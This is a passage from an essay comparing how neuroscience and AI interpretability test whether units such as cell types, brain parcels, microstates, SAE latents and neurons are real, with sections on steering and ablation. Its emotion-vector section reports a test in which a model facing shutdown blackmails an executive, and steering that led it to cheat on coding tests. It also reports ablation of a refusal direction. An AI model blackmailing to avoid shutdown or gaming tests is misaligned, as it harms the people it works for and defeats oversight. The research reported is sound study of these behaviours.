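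Random pairing is a weak baseline, though. Heap and colleagues found single-word latents in untrained networks, so two such networks given the same text would both yield a latent for "trainers", and those latents would correlate almost perfectly. The comparison should therefore include a pair of re-randomised models, and only matches between the trained models beyond that pair's level should count.

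Using SAEs on both models weakens the evidence further, because both SAEs can produce the same artifact. In absorption, for example, if one SAE's latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short", the other's probably fails too, because both models learn how "short" is spelled and are trained on text in which it is common. The two broad latents then match, including in their failure on "short". The models start from independent weights, but the artifact comes from the objective and the text, which they share.

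It would be more convincing to use a different method on each model, such as an SAE on one and labelled probes or a division of the weights on the other. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons, without any decomposition, across GPT-2 models trained from five seeds, using randomly rotated neurons as the baseline. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had clear counterparts in the other models. These can't be artifacts of an SAE, because none was used to find them. A neuron without a counterpart isn't necessarily unreal, because two networks may represent the same features in different combinations of neurons, or learn different features.

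### Ranking the four cases

Independence is worth something only where the measurements agree, so the ranking has to take account of both.

| Rank | Units | Most independent check | Errors the measurements could share | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell types | Firing and shape, for types defined by genes | Damage to the cell | High for families, partial for fine types |
| 2 | Parcels | Cell layers in slices of brain | Anatomists' knowledge of earlier maps | High for early visual areas, uneven elsewhere |
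| 3 | Microstates | fMRI and reports of thought | Alertness, head movement | Contradictory for three of the four maps |
| 4 | SAE latents | Latents in another model | Training text, the SAE's objective | Well above chance, but with a weak baseline |

Parcels rank above microstates because a microscope and a scanner find the same edge of the primary visual area, whereas people's reports don't pick out the same states as the clustering. One could argue for the opposite order, since a person's report is more independent of an EEG than one MRI scan is of another. Latents come last because of how researchers have tested them so far, and this could change quickly, since it is much easier to train another network than to obtain another brain. The ranking applies to each field's best units, and a typical fine cell type has weaker independent support than the primary visual area does.

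## Intervening on a unit to test whether it has effects

To find out whether a unit has effects, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. Finding a match for the unit is not enough, because a latent can match a latent in another model, and a cell type can match a firing pattern, without either having any effect.

The philosopher Ian Hacking made this kind of test central to the question of what is real. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described a Stanford experiment in which physicists searched for quarks by measuring the electric charge on a small ball of niobium. They altered the charge by spraying the ball with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". He was persuaded because the physicists had successfully used electrons to investigate something else. Experiments on electrons alone would not have persuaded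 him, since people can experiment on something that turns out not to exist.

The argument is convincing for electrons, which are separate and identical. It is weaker for units whose boundaries are in dispute, because an effect shows that whatever the researcher changed matters, but not that it was a single unit.

### Mixtures that look causal

Suppose a network's activation $h$ drives outcome A through a direction $a$, and outcome B through a perpendicular direction $b$, so that $A=a\cdot h$ and $B=b\cdot h$. Both directions have length one. A decomposition finds neither of them, and returns the direction midway between them:

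$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}$$

Adding $u$ to the activation changes A by $a\cdot u=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ and B by the same amount. A researcher who measured only A would see a strong, repeatable effect and might conclude that $u$ is the unit responsible for it.

Comparing $u$ with random directions would not expose the mistake. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction of length one typically changes A by only about 0.016, and $u$ changes it about 45 times as much. The comparison can rule out a cruder error, crediting $u$ with an effect that any push of the same size would have had. Even for that purpose, random directions may be too weak a control, because pushes may have little effect in directions along which the network's activations hardly ever vary. The difference between the network's activations on two random texts is a stricter control.

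Comparing $u$ with neighbouring units is more useful. Steering by 1 along $a$ changes A by 1 and does not change B, so $a$ is stronger and more specific than $u$. However, specificity depends on which outcomes the researcher measures. If the outcomes were the sum A + B and the difference A − B, $u$ would change only the sum while $a$ would change both, so $u$ would look more specific. The researcher therefore needs a separate reason for choosing the outcomes, such as evidence that A and B vary separately in ordinary use.

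A very large intervention can put a system in a state it never enters by itself, so the test should include interventions that keep the unit's activity within its normal range. The effect should grow with the size of the intervention over at least part of that range.

Finally, the researcher should remove the unit as well as add it. Adding it shows that it can produce the effect, and removing it tests whether the system normally depends on it. If removing it has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because another part of the system may have taken over its role.

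### Steering and ablation in language models

To *steer* a language model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs. To *ablate* the direction, the researcher subtracts whatever component the activations have along it. If $v$ has length one, the two operations are

$$h\to h+\alpha v\qquad\text{and}\qquad h\to h-(v\cdot h)\,v .$$

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues intervened on a direction for refusal in chat models. Ablating it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They found the direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, without a sparse autoencoder.

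*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known early evidence that SAE latents have effects. The team found latents for deception, sycophancy and bias in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and changed the model's outputs by manipulating them. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. When the team held it at ten times its highest observed value, the model began describing itself as the bridge. A random direction would be unlikely to have this effect, but the latent never reaches that value without intervention, so the result doesn't show what it does on an ordinary input. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their latents captured the model's computations.

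The next step was to compare latents with simpler ways of steering. *AxBench* (2025) did this on Google's Gemma 2 models, with hundreds of concepts. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. This penalises overdoses, since a reply that mentions nothing but bridges doesn't follow the instruction. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive.

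Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. When they used labelled data to select and label the latents, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. Latents chosen using only the interpretability parts of their pipeline also had surprisingly strong effects on what their labels described. Poor labels and selection, rather than poor directions, therefore probably caused much of the earlier failure. But a supervised search through a large enough dictionary may find useful directions even if the dictionary is random, so a frozen decoder should go through the same pipeline.

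Neither result shows whether latents are real. AxBench measures how well a method controls the model, and the winning method, a prompt, isn't a unit of the network. A real unit might also steer the model poorly, for example if the model uses it only in combination with others.

### Which claims an intervention supports

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The first rung covers associations, the second the effects of interventions, and the third counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. The table applies their analysis to refusal.

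| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from the activations | The activations carry information about refusal | The model uses that information |
| Steering along a direction changes how often the model refuses | The direction is a way to control refusal on prompts like those tested | The direction is the model's own variable for refusal |
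| Changing one component changes refusals | The component can affect refusal | It is the only component that can, or a necessary one |

Joshi and colleagues argue that showing a direction is the model's own variable requires evidence that it works on new kinds of text, affects little else, and combines predictably with the model's other computations. They also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Part of that gap comes from convention, because they judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers often use loosely.

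They may be too pessimistic about counterfactuals, which they regard as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers can run a network twice on exactly the same prompt, with and without an edit, which is impossible with a brain. This answers the counterfactual question for that edit. It remains uncertain whether the edit changed one concept or several, as in the example of $u$.

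### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested emotion vectors at several strengths, with both signs and alongside neighbouring vectors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. To compute each vector, the team averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral text. These vectors come from labelled data rather than unsupervised decomposition, but the same tests would apply to latents.

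In one experiment, the model chose between 64 activities in pairs, and the team turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The "blissful" vector tended to be more active on high-scoring activities, and the "hostile" vector on low-scoring ones. The team then steered with each vector on the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over a rival half the time, it would now choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

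Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector's natural activity had predicted the scores. This is better evidence than any single effect, because a general disturbance would not reproduce the order of 35 emotions. The steering was strong, though, at half the average length of the activations.

Much weaker steering changed behaviour in a test where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. At a strength of 0.05, steering towards "desperate" led to blackmail in 72% of runs, and steering away from "calm" led to it in 66%. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" brought the rate to zero. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect can't simply depend on whether an emotion is pleasant.

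Researchers need to test a unit at several strengths. With the "angry" unit, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined, because at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. A single test at a high strength would have missed most of the effect.

However, the "desperate" vector could still be a mixture. Stories about desperate people also contain urgency and fear, and each might have its own direction and effects. If "desperate" and "calm" were two ends of one direction, their opposite effects would be one result counted twice, but the team's coding tests suggest that they aren't. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" made the model cheat more often on tests it could not pass honestly. But steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, while in one example steering towards "desperate"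 produced cheating with no visible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that representations of emotion concepts influence the model's behaviour. The evidence for this is strong, and the conclusion holds even if the vectors are mixtures.

### Latents that look alike but act differently

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two latents that both seem to represent the colour green. The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs what later layers compute. Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

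The second latent was connected to later latents for colour codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting this latent changed the answer to the code for blue. So the latent did have effects, though not on the first prompt. Negative results in general cannot rule out that a unit has effects, because a researcher can test only a few of the situations in which it might matter.

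Goel and colleagues then tested whether a latent's connections predict its effects. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. They had a language model rank the latents in each group. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information given about each latent | Score |
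|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus the later latents it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first row is the most worrying because the texts that activate a latent are the usual basis for naming it, yet in these groups they predicted its effect hardly better than chance. Connections helped only modestly, since a score of 0.355 puts the right latent at an average rank of about 2.1 out of four, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Although the test covered only ten groups, which the researchers chose because they were hard to tell apart, the result is a good reason not to infer what a latent does from what activates it.

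### Switching cell types on and off

With *optogenetics*, neuroscientists can switch on the cells that use a particular gene. They breed mice in which those cells also make an enzyme called Cre. They then inject a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive channel, written backwards so that it works only after Cre has flipped it. Blue light from an optical fibre opens the channel and makes these cells fire within milliseconds, without affecting their neighbours. Other light-sensitive proteins silence cells instead.

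One of the clearest results concerns AgRP neurons, a small group in the hypothalamus named after a protein they release. In 2011, Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate these neurons in well-fed mice, which began eating within minutes. The mice ate more when the light activated more of the neurons or made them fire faster. Activating POMC neurons, which lie among the AgRP neurons, reduced eating.

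Removal also had a strong effect, but only in adults. In 2005 Serge Luquet and colleagues killed the AgRP neurons of adult mice, and the mice stopped eating. When they did the same to newborns, the mice ate almost normally, presumably because the developing brain compensated. A researcher who had tested only newborns might have concluded that these neurons don't matter for feeding.

AgRP neurons therefore pass nearly every control described above. But in 2017 John Campbell and colleagues sequenced cells from this part of the hypothalamus and found two clusters of AgRP neurons. The light in the earlier experiments would have activated both clusters, so those experiments support treating AgRP neurons as a group but provide no evidence about whether the division into two is real.

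The same is true of most optogenetic work in the cortex. Mice bred to make Cre wherever the gene *Sst* is active give access to about twenty of the 60 inhibitory types that Gouwens and colleagues used. A single gene rarely picks out one fine cluster, because distinguishing a cluster usually takes a combination of genes. Researchers can target cells in which two genes are both active, but they need new mice or new viruses for each combination.

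Neuroscientists have tested a few narrower types this way. In 2023 Sherry Jingjing Wu and colleagues examined the connections of three subtypes of Sst neuron. Each connected preferentially to particular excitatory cells, and two connected to the same kind of cell but on different parts of its dendrites. In 2024 Renata Batista-Brito's group activated Sst-Chodl neurons, a rare type with unusually long axons, and found that doing so synchronised activity across the cortex and promoted sleep. However, Sst-Chodl neurons are so distinct that they have their own subclass in the mouse brain atlas, two levels above its clusters.

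The fruit fly again allows finer tests, because researchers can often target a single cell type. In 2014 Salil Bidaye and colleagues activated the two pairs of "moonwalker" neurons, and the flies walked backwards. Flies with silenced moonwalker neurons had trouble backing away from a dead end.

Broad classes and some distinctive types have specific effects, but nobody has tested most of the atlas's 5,322 clusters. A proper test of a border between clusters would activate equal numbers of cells on each side and compare the effects. It would also need to compare two halves of a single cluster, because if effects vary smoothly along a gradient, the halves will differ too, and a difference between neighbouring clusters will not be evidence for the border.

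### Stimulation, lesions and the borders of parcels

Surgeons have stimulated the exposed cortex of awake patients for about a century. In 1937 Wilder Penfield and Edwin Boldrey reported that stimulation in front of the central sulcus, the deep fold between the motor and sensory strips, mostly caused movement, while stimulation behind it mostly caused sensations such as tingling. Moving the electrode along either strip changed which part of the body was affected.

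These results support both of the competing ways to divide this part of the cortex, since the border along the fold and the border between hand and face, which resting connectivity picks out, each separate places with different effects. The border along the fold gave the Desikan atlas a negative score in Zhi and colleagues' test because the two hand areas are active together, so a border can matter causally without showing up in measures of shared activity. Neither border is exact, since Penfield and Boldrey also found some movements behind the fold and some sensations in front of it.

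Stimulation from outside the head is much less precise. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held over the scalp induces currents in the brain. If the stimulated area has a blurred edge with a standard deviation of 10 mm, even an abrupt change in the response will appear spread over about 26 mm as the coil moves. Like averaging over people, this can make it hard to distinguish a sharp border from a gradient.

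*Transcranial magnetic stimulation with intracranial recording in humans and primates*, a review of 13 studies, reports that the effects of stimulation spread from neurons near the coil to remote regions. Brain Products' *Methodology for characterizing network activations with neuro-navigated TMS and EEG* summarises a study in which researchers used fMRI to locate parts of the default mode and attention networks in each person, then stimulated them. The activity spread differently from the two networks, and the patterns were highly reproducible across sessions. This is good evidence that the networks differ in their effects, but the targets were well inside the networks, so the results don't show where either network ends.

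The same stimulation can also have different effects at different times. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for brain data, describes an analysis of more than 10,000 electrical stimulations inside the brains of 36 people with epilepsy. Activity across the whole brain before a stimulation predicted the response far better than activity at a single site. A researcher comparing two sides of a border would therefore need many repetitions on each side, or a way to match the brain's state across stimulations.

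Lesions are usually even weaker evidence about borders, because strokes follow blood vessels and often damage several neighbouring areas together. The visual cortex is an exception. The second and third visual areas are each split into two strips on opposite sides of the primary area, one for the upper half of the visual field and one for the lower. In 1991 Jonathan Horton and William Hoyt described two patients with damage to the second and third areas who had lost one quarter of their view, with a sharp horizontal edge. Ragged damage within the primary area would be unlikely to produce such a straight edge, because the upper and lower halves of the view meet there. In the second and third areas, even ragged damage can destroy one strip and spare the other. The layout of these areas therefore explains a sharp edge that would otherwise be a surprising coincidence.

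### Stimulating the brain and counting microstates

Several groups have stimulated the brain and then measured EEG microstates. In the most thorough comparison, *EEG microstates reveal differential network dynamics*, Griškova-Bulanova, Tarailis and colleagues tested 42 healthy adults in four sessions each. In three sessions, they passed a weak current for 20 minutes between the left side of the back of the head and the opposite cheek. The current was constant, alternating at the person's own theta frequency (4 to 8 cycles a second), or a combination of the two. The fourth session was a sham, with current only briefly at the beginning and end. They recorded resting EEG before and after each session and analyzed it using the four standard microstate maps.

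Compared with the sham, microstate A increased and B decreased after all three kinds of current. C took up less of the recording after the two oscillating currents. D became more frequent after the oscillating currents but shorter after the constant one. Of 48 tests comparing real and sham stimulation (three currents, four microstates and four measures), 30 were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce two or three.

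The results for A and B are less convincing than this suggests. The team compared all three currents with the same sham session, so an unusual sham session would make all three appear to have the same effect. There is some sign that it was unusual. Before any stimulation, A took up more of the recording in the sham session than in the constant-current session, and the difference disappeared afterwards. Several measures of B also differed at the start. The results for D are more reliable because its starting values were similar. D also differed between the constant and oscillating currents when the team compared them directly. An unusual sham session can't explain that difference because it would affect both equally.

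Other studies of constant current disagree about D:

| Study | Participants | Stimulation | Microstate D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griškova-Bulanova and colleagues | 42 healthy adults | One session, back of the head | Shorter |
| *Repeated prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation improves behavioral regulation* | Young adults with problematic smartphone use | Repeated sessions, front of the head | More frequent |
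| Biačková, Laskov and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation in affecting neuropsychiatric symptoms of post-COVID syndrome* | 26 people with lasting symptoms after COVID-19 | 20 sessions, front of the head | No significant change |

The first two results may both be right, since the electrodes were in different places. The third is weak evidence of no effect because, with 13 people in each group and a strict correction for multiple tests, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or larger.

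Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) may also change microstates, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In *EEG Microstate Alterations in Anhedonia Subtypes of Major Depressive Disorder*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people with depression two weeks of TMS, after which microstate A lasted longer. They acknowledge that the study had no sham group, and the patients' depression had also improved greatly, so the change could have come from the stimulation, the improvement in depression or the passage of time.

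Even in a perfect sham-controlled trial of this kind, the researcher would control the current, not a microstate. The current can alter the excitability of neurons, the strength of rhythms and the person's alertness, and any of these can change the statistics of the labels. For example, the 42-person trial used the labelling method that ties durations to the peaks of field power. If stimulation reduced the number of peaks from 20 to 18 a second, the lowest possible average duration would rise from 50 to 56 milliseconds, whether or not the brain had any discrete states. The shares of time spent in each microstate also have to add up to 100%, so an increase in A's share forces a decrease in at least one other.

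The same problem affects claims that microstates influence behaviour. *Gamma Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation Enhances Working Memory Ability in Healthy People* reports that a fast alternating current improved working memory, reduced microstate C and increased B and D. In Pearl's terms, the study intervened on the current and observed both outcomes. The relation between microstates and memory is therefore only an association, because the current may have changed each separately.

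A better test would detect microstates as they happen and deliver a brief pulse whenever microstate C began. In other sessions, it would deliver the same number of pulses during other microstates or at random times. If only the pulses during C disrupted a particular task, the activity present during C would matter for that task. Experimenters would also have to match field power and alpha phase at the time of the pulses across conditions, because both differ between microstates and could produce the effect by themselves.

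Neurofeedback comes closer to changing a microstate directly. In 2016 Laura Diaz Hernandez and colleagues trained healthy volunteers to increase microstate D by showing them how much of it their EEG contained. The volunteers partly succeeded, but they may have done so by changing their alertness or focus of attention, which would also have changed much else in the brain.

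## Comparing learned features with the network's own neurons

A network's neurons are units that no analyst had to discover. Researchers train SAEs because they expect latents to be better units than neurons, and for several years most of the field took this for granted. In autumn 2026, one of the researchers who first argued against neurons as units changed his mind.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

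The case began with InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied at OpenAI. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The group also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while SAE latents from the same layer scored much higher. The same year, an OpenAI project used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

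The superposition hypothesis seemed to explain all this. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by mixing unrelated features in the same neurons. If so, the features in one neuron don't form a meaningful group, and researchers have to separate them before interpreting them.

But a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features as

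$$n_1=\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad n_2=\frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Two neurons can both respond to the same two features even when the feature directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of feature directions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that a network could also represent features nonlinearly or have no separate features. Neurons that respond to several features are thus evidence that neurons aren't features, but much weaker evidence that features outnumber neurons.

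### The cat and car neuron again

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including himself, had misread the early evidence. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1 detects a V shape. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team reached this view. Researchers used to study a neuron by synthesising the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so these images picked up stray whiskers and fur. The team kept the synthesis closer to the neuron's behaviour on real images and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. Fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

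This is the right kind of evidence, since a neuron that detects a shared property should respond to other things that have it. However, people can easily find V shapes in pictures when they are looking for them. A stricter test would give one group of judges the description "V shape" and another group "cat face or car front", then compare how well each group predicts the neuron's activity on new images.

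The team concluded that the dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses the combination that supposedly hid the car, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. In the most extreme case 高 describes, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons merged related detectors, such as those for curves at different angles, instead of mixing unrelated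 ones.

These results are evidence against the idea that having too few neurons is enough to produce arbitrary mixtures. They are weaker evidence against superposition, which appeared in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks only when features were sparse, meaning rarely active. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict mixing in a layer that detects them.

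The effect of network width also closely resembles feature splitting in SAEs. How finely neurons divide cars depends on the width the network's designer chose, although neurons do not depend on an analyst's seed or dictionary size.

### Ninety per cent with one job

Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata treats each sign, or *pole*, separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, his team estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

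Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron acquires new uses that develop from its existing ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

He warns that the 90% figure depends on the neuron's depth in the network, what counts as a single thing, and how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for things such as other voyages and steam engines. In smaller samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons with strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against treating any such score as precise.

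It would be a mistake to compare the 90% directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, the tools and the criterion have all changed. A more serious problem is that some chain of associations connects almost any two concepts. Suppose a share $s$ of poles really have one job, and the judge always recognises them but also finds a single job in a share $q$ of the arbitrary mixtures. The judge will then report

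$$s+(1-s)\,q .$$

If $q$ is 0.5, a report of 90% means that 80% of poles have one job. If $q$ is 0.8, the same report means that only 50% do. One could measure $q$ by combining the activating texts of two unrelated neurons and asking the same judge to explain the combined set.

The order in which a neuron acquires its uses is harder to explain away. If the theory is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" earlier in training than to "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that every neuron he has watched during training has grown this way.

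### Measuring what neurons contribute

The companion paper, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tests neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides most of the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. On input $x$, the neurons of a layer together add

$$\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

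to the residual stream, where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed direction. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, except that the network itself uses this dictionary.

Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2 (in natural logarithms), that rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. The effect is small, but removing the weakest part of almost any description does little harm. A fairer baseline would rotate the activations at random and keep the largest 7.8% of the new coordinates. After a random rotation, the coordinates of any long vector roughly follow a bell curve, so the ones kept would carry only about 38% of the sum of squares. If the loss then rose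 by much more than 2.9%, that would show that neurons are a special set of directions.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A description such as "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Denver. The better comparison is with passages on closely related subjects that do not activate the neuron. A judge with high accuracy can also produce many false alarms. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, only about 2% of the passages it picks out will strongly activate the neuron.

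The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which raised the loss to $L_{\text{off}}$, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted token by token from the description. The share of the damage that this repaired was

$$\frac{L_{\text{off}}-L_{\text{sim}}}{L_{\text{off}}-L_{\text{best}}}=73\%,$$

where $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the loss with the predicted values and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the loss after the most repair possible in this test. Leaving the neuron off would score 0. This is better evidence than the detection score because it depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. But the denominator matters. If the most one could repair were half of the total damage, 73% would mean about 37% of the total.

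The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description used to write such text captures something that strongly activates the neuron, but it may cover only one meaning of a neuron that has several.

These results mainly concern strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, and they also depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recommends tests on nonsense, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on attempts to bypass its safety training. The post also suggests simply reading the prompt as a useful baseline for judging how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

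### Modes and the return of clustering

To determine how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it each time it was active and which later ones used its output. They clustered these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

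Clustering brings back choices that using neurons as units was supposed to avoid. The analyst has to decide how similar two circuits must be to share a mode, and how small a mode's effect must be before it no longer counts. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) had already used circuits to divide neurons in vision models, but it treated the parts as separate features mixed together in one neuron. The same division can therefore support treating either the neuron or the feature as the basic unit.

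How many jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron was active did not mention John.

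Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some consistency is guaranteed, because a neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of one fixed direction. But that direction could have been a blend of unrelated concepts, so the low figure is still evidence for neurons.

### Replications and replies

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that networks are easy to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But these commercial incentives don't give Goodfire an obvious reason to prefer neurons to SAEs, since its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model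 latents* announced an image editor built on an SAE.

Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model produces an answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

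*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the closest check on Goodfire's sparsity result, finds the model less sparse. It points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

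inneratom-ai then applied that limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could read that many contributions for every token, however clear each one was. But the rise doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, because a larger model may simply bring more knowledge to each prediction.

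The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens before measuring the neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

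Several researchers are unconvinced by the larger claim. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

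Some older evidence suggests they matter a good deal. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components described the image network AlexNet more completely than neurons did, and were easier to interpret. Principal components capture as much variance as possible, which gives them an advantage in completeness, but nothing in their definition makes them easy to interpret. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result may not apply to modern networks.

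### Neurons and features at different levels

Neurons may be good units for some parts of a network and learned features for others. A neuron is special because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The residual stream has no comparable units, because rotating its coordinates and adjusting the weights that read and write them would leave the model's output unchanged.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons and 4,096 residual stream dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. If every neuron wrote something different, their directions would have to overlap. Clean neurons therefore make superposition in the residual stream more likely, unless many neurons write the same thing.

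Linsefors (2026) takes roughly this position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons, because interference everywhere would add too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still regard neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They add that even a perfect list of features would not make the weights easy to read, since the narrow residual stream can make features that never occur together appear strongly connected.

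An intervention could help decide between neurons and a latent within one layer. Let $a$ be the vector of neuron activations and let $e\cdot a$ be the quantity that determines the latent's activity. The researcher changes the activations by some $\delta$ with

$$e\cdot\delta=0 ,$$

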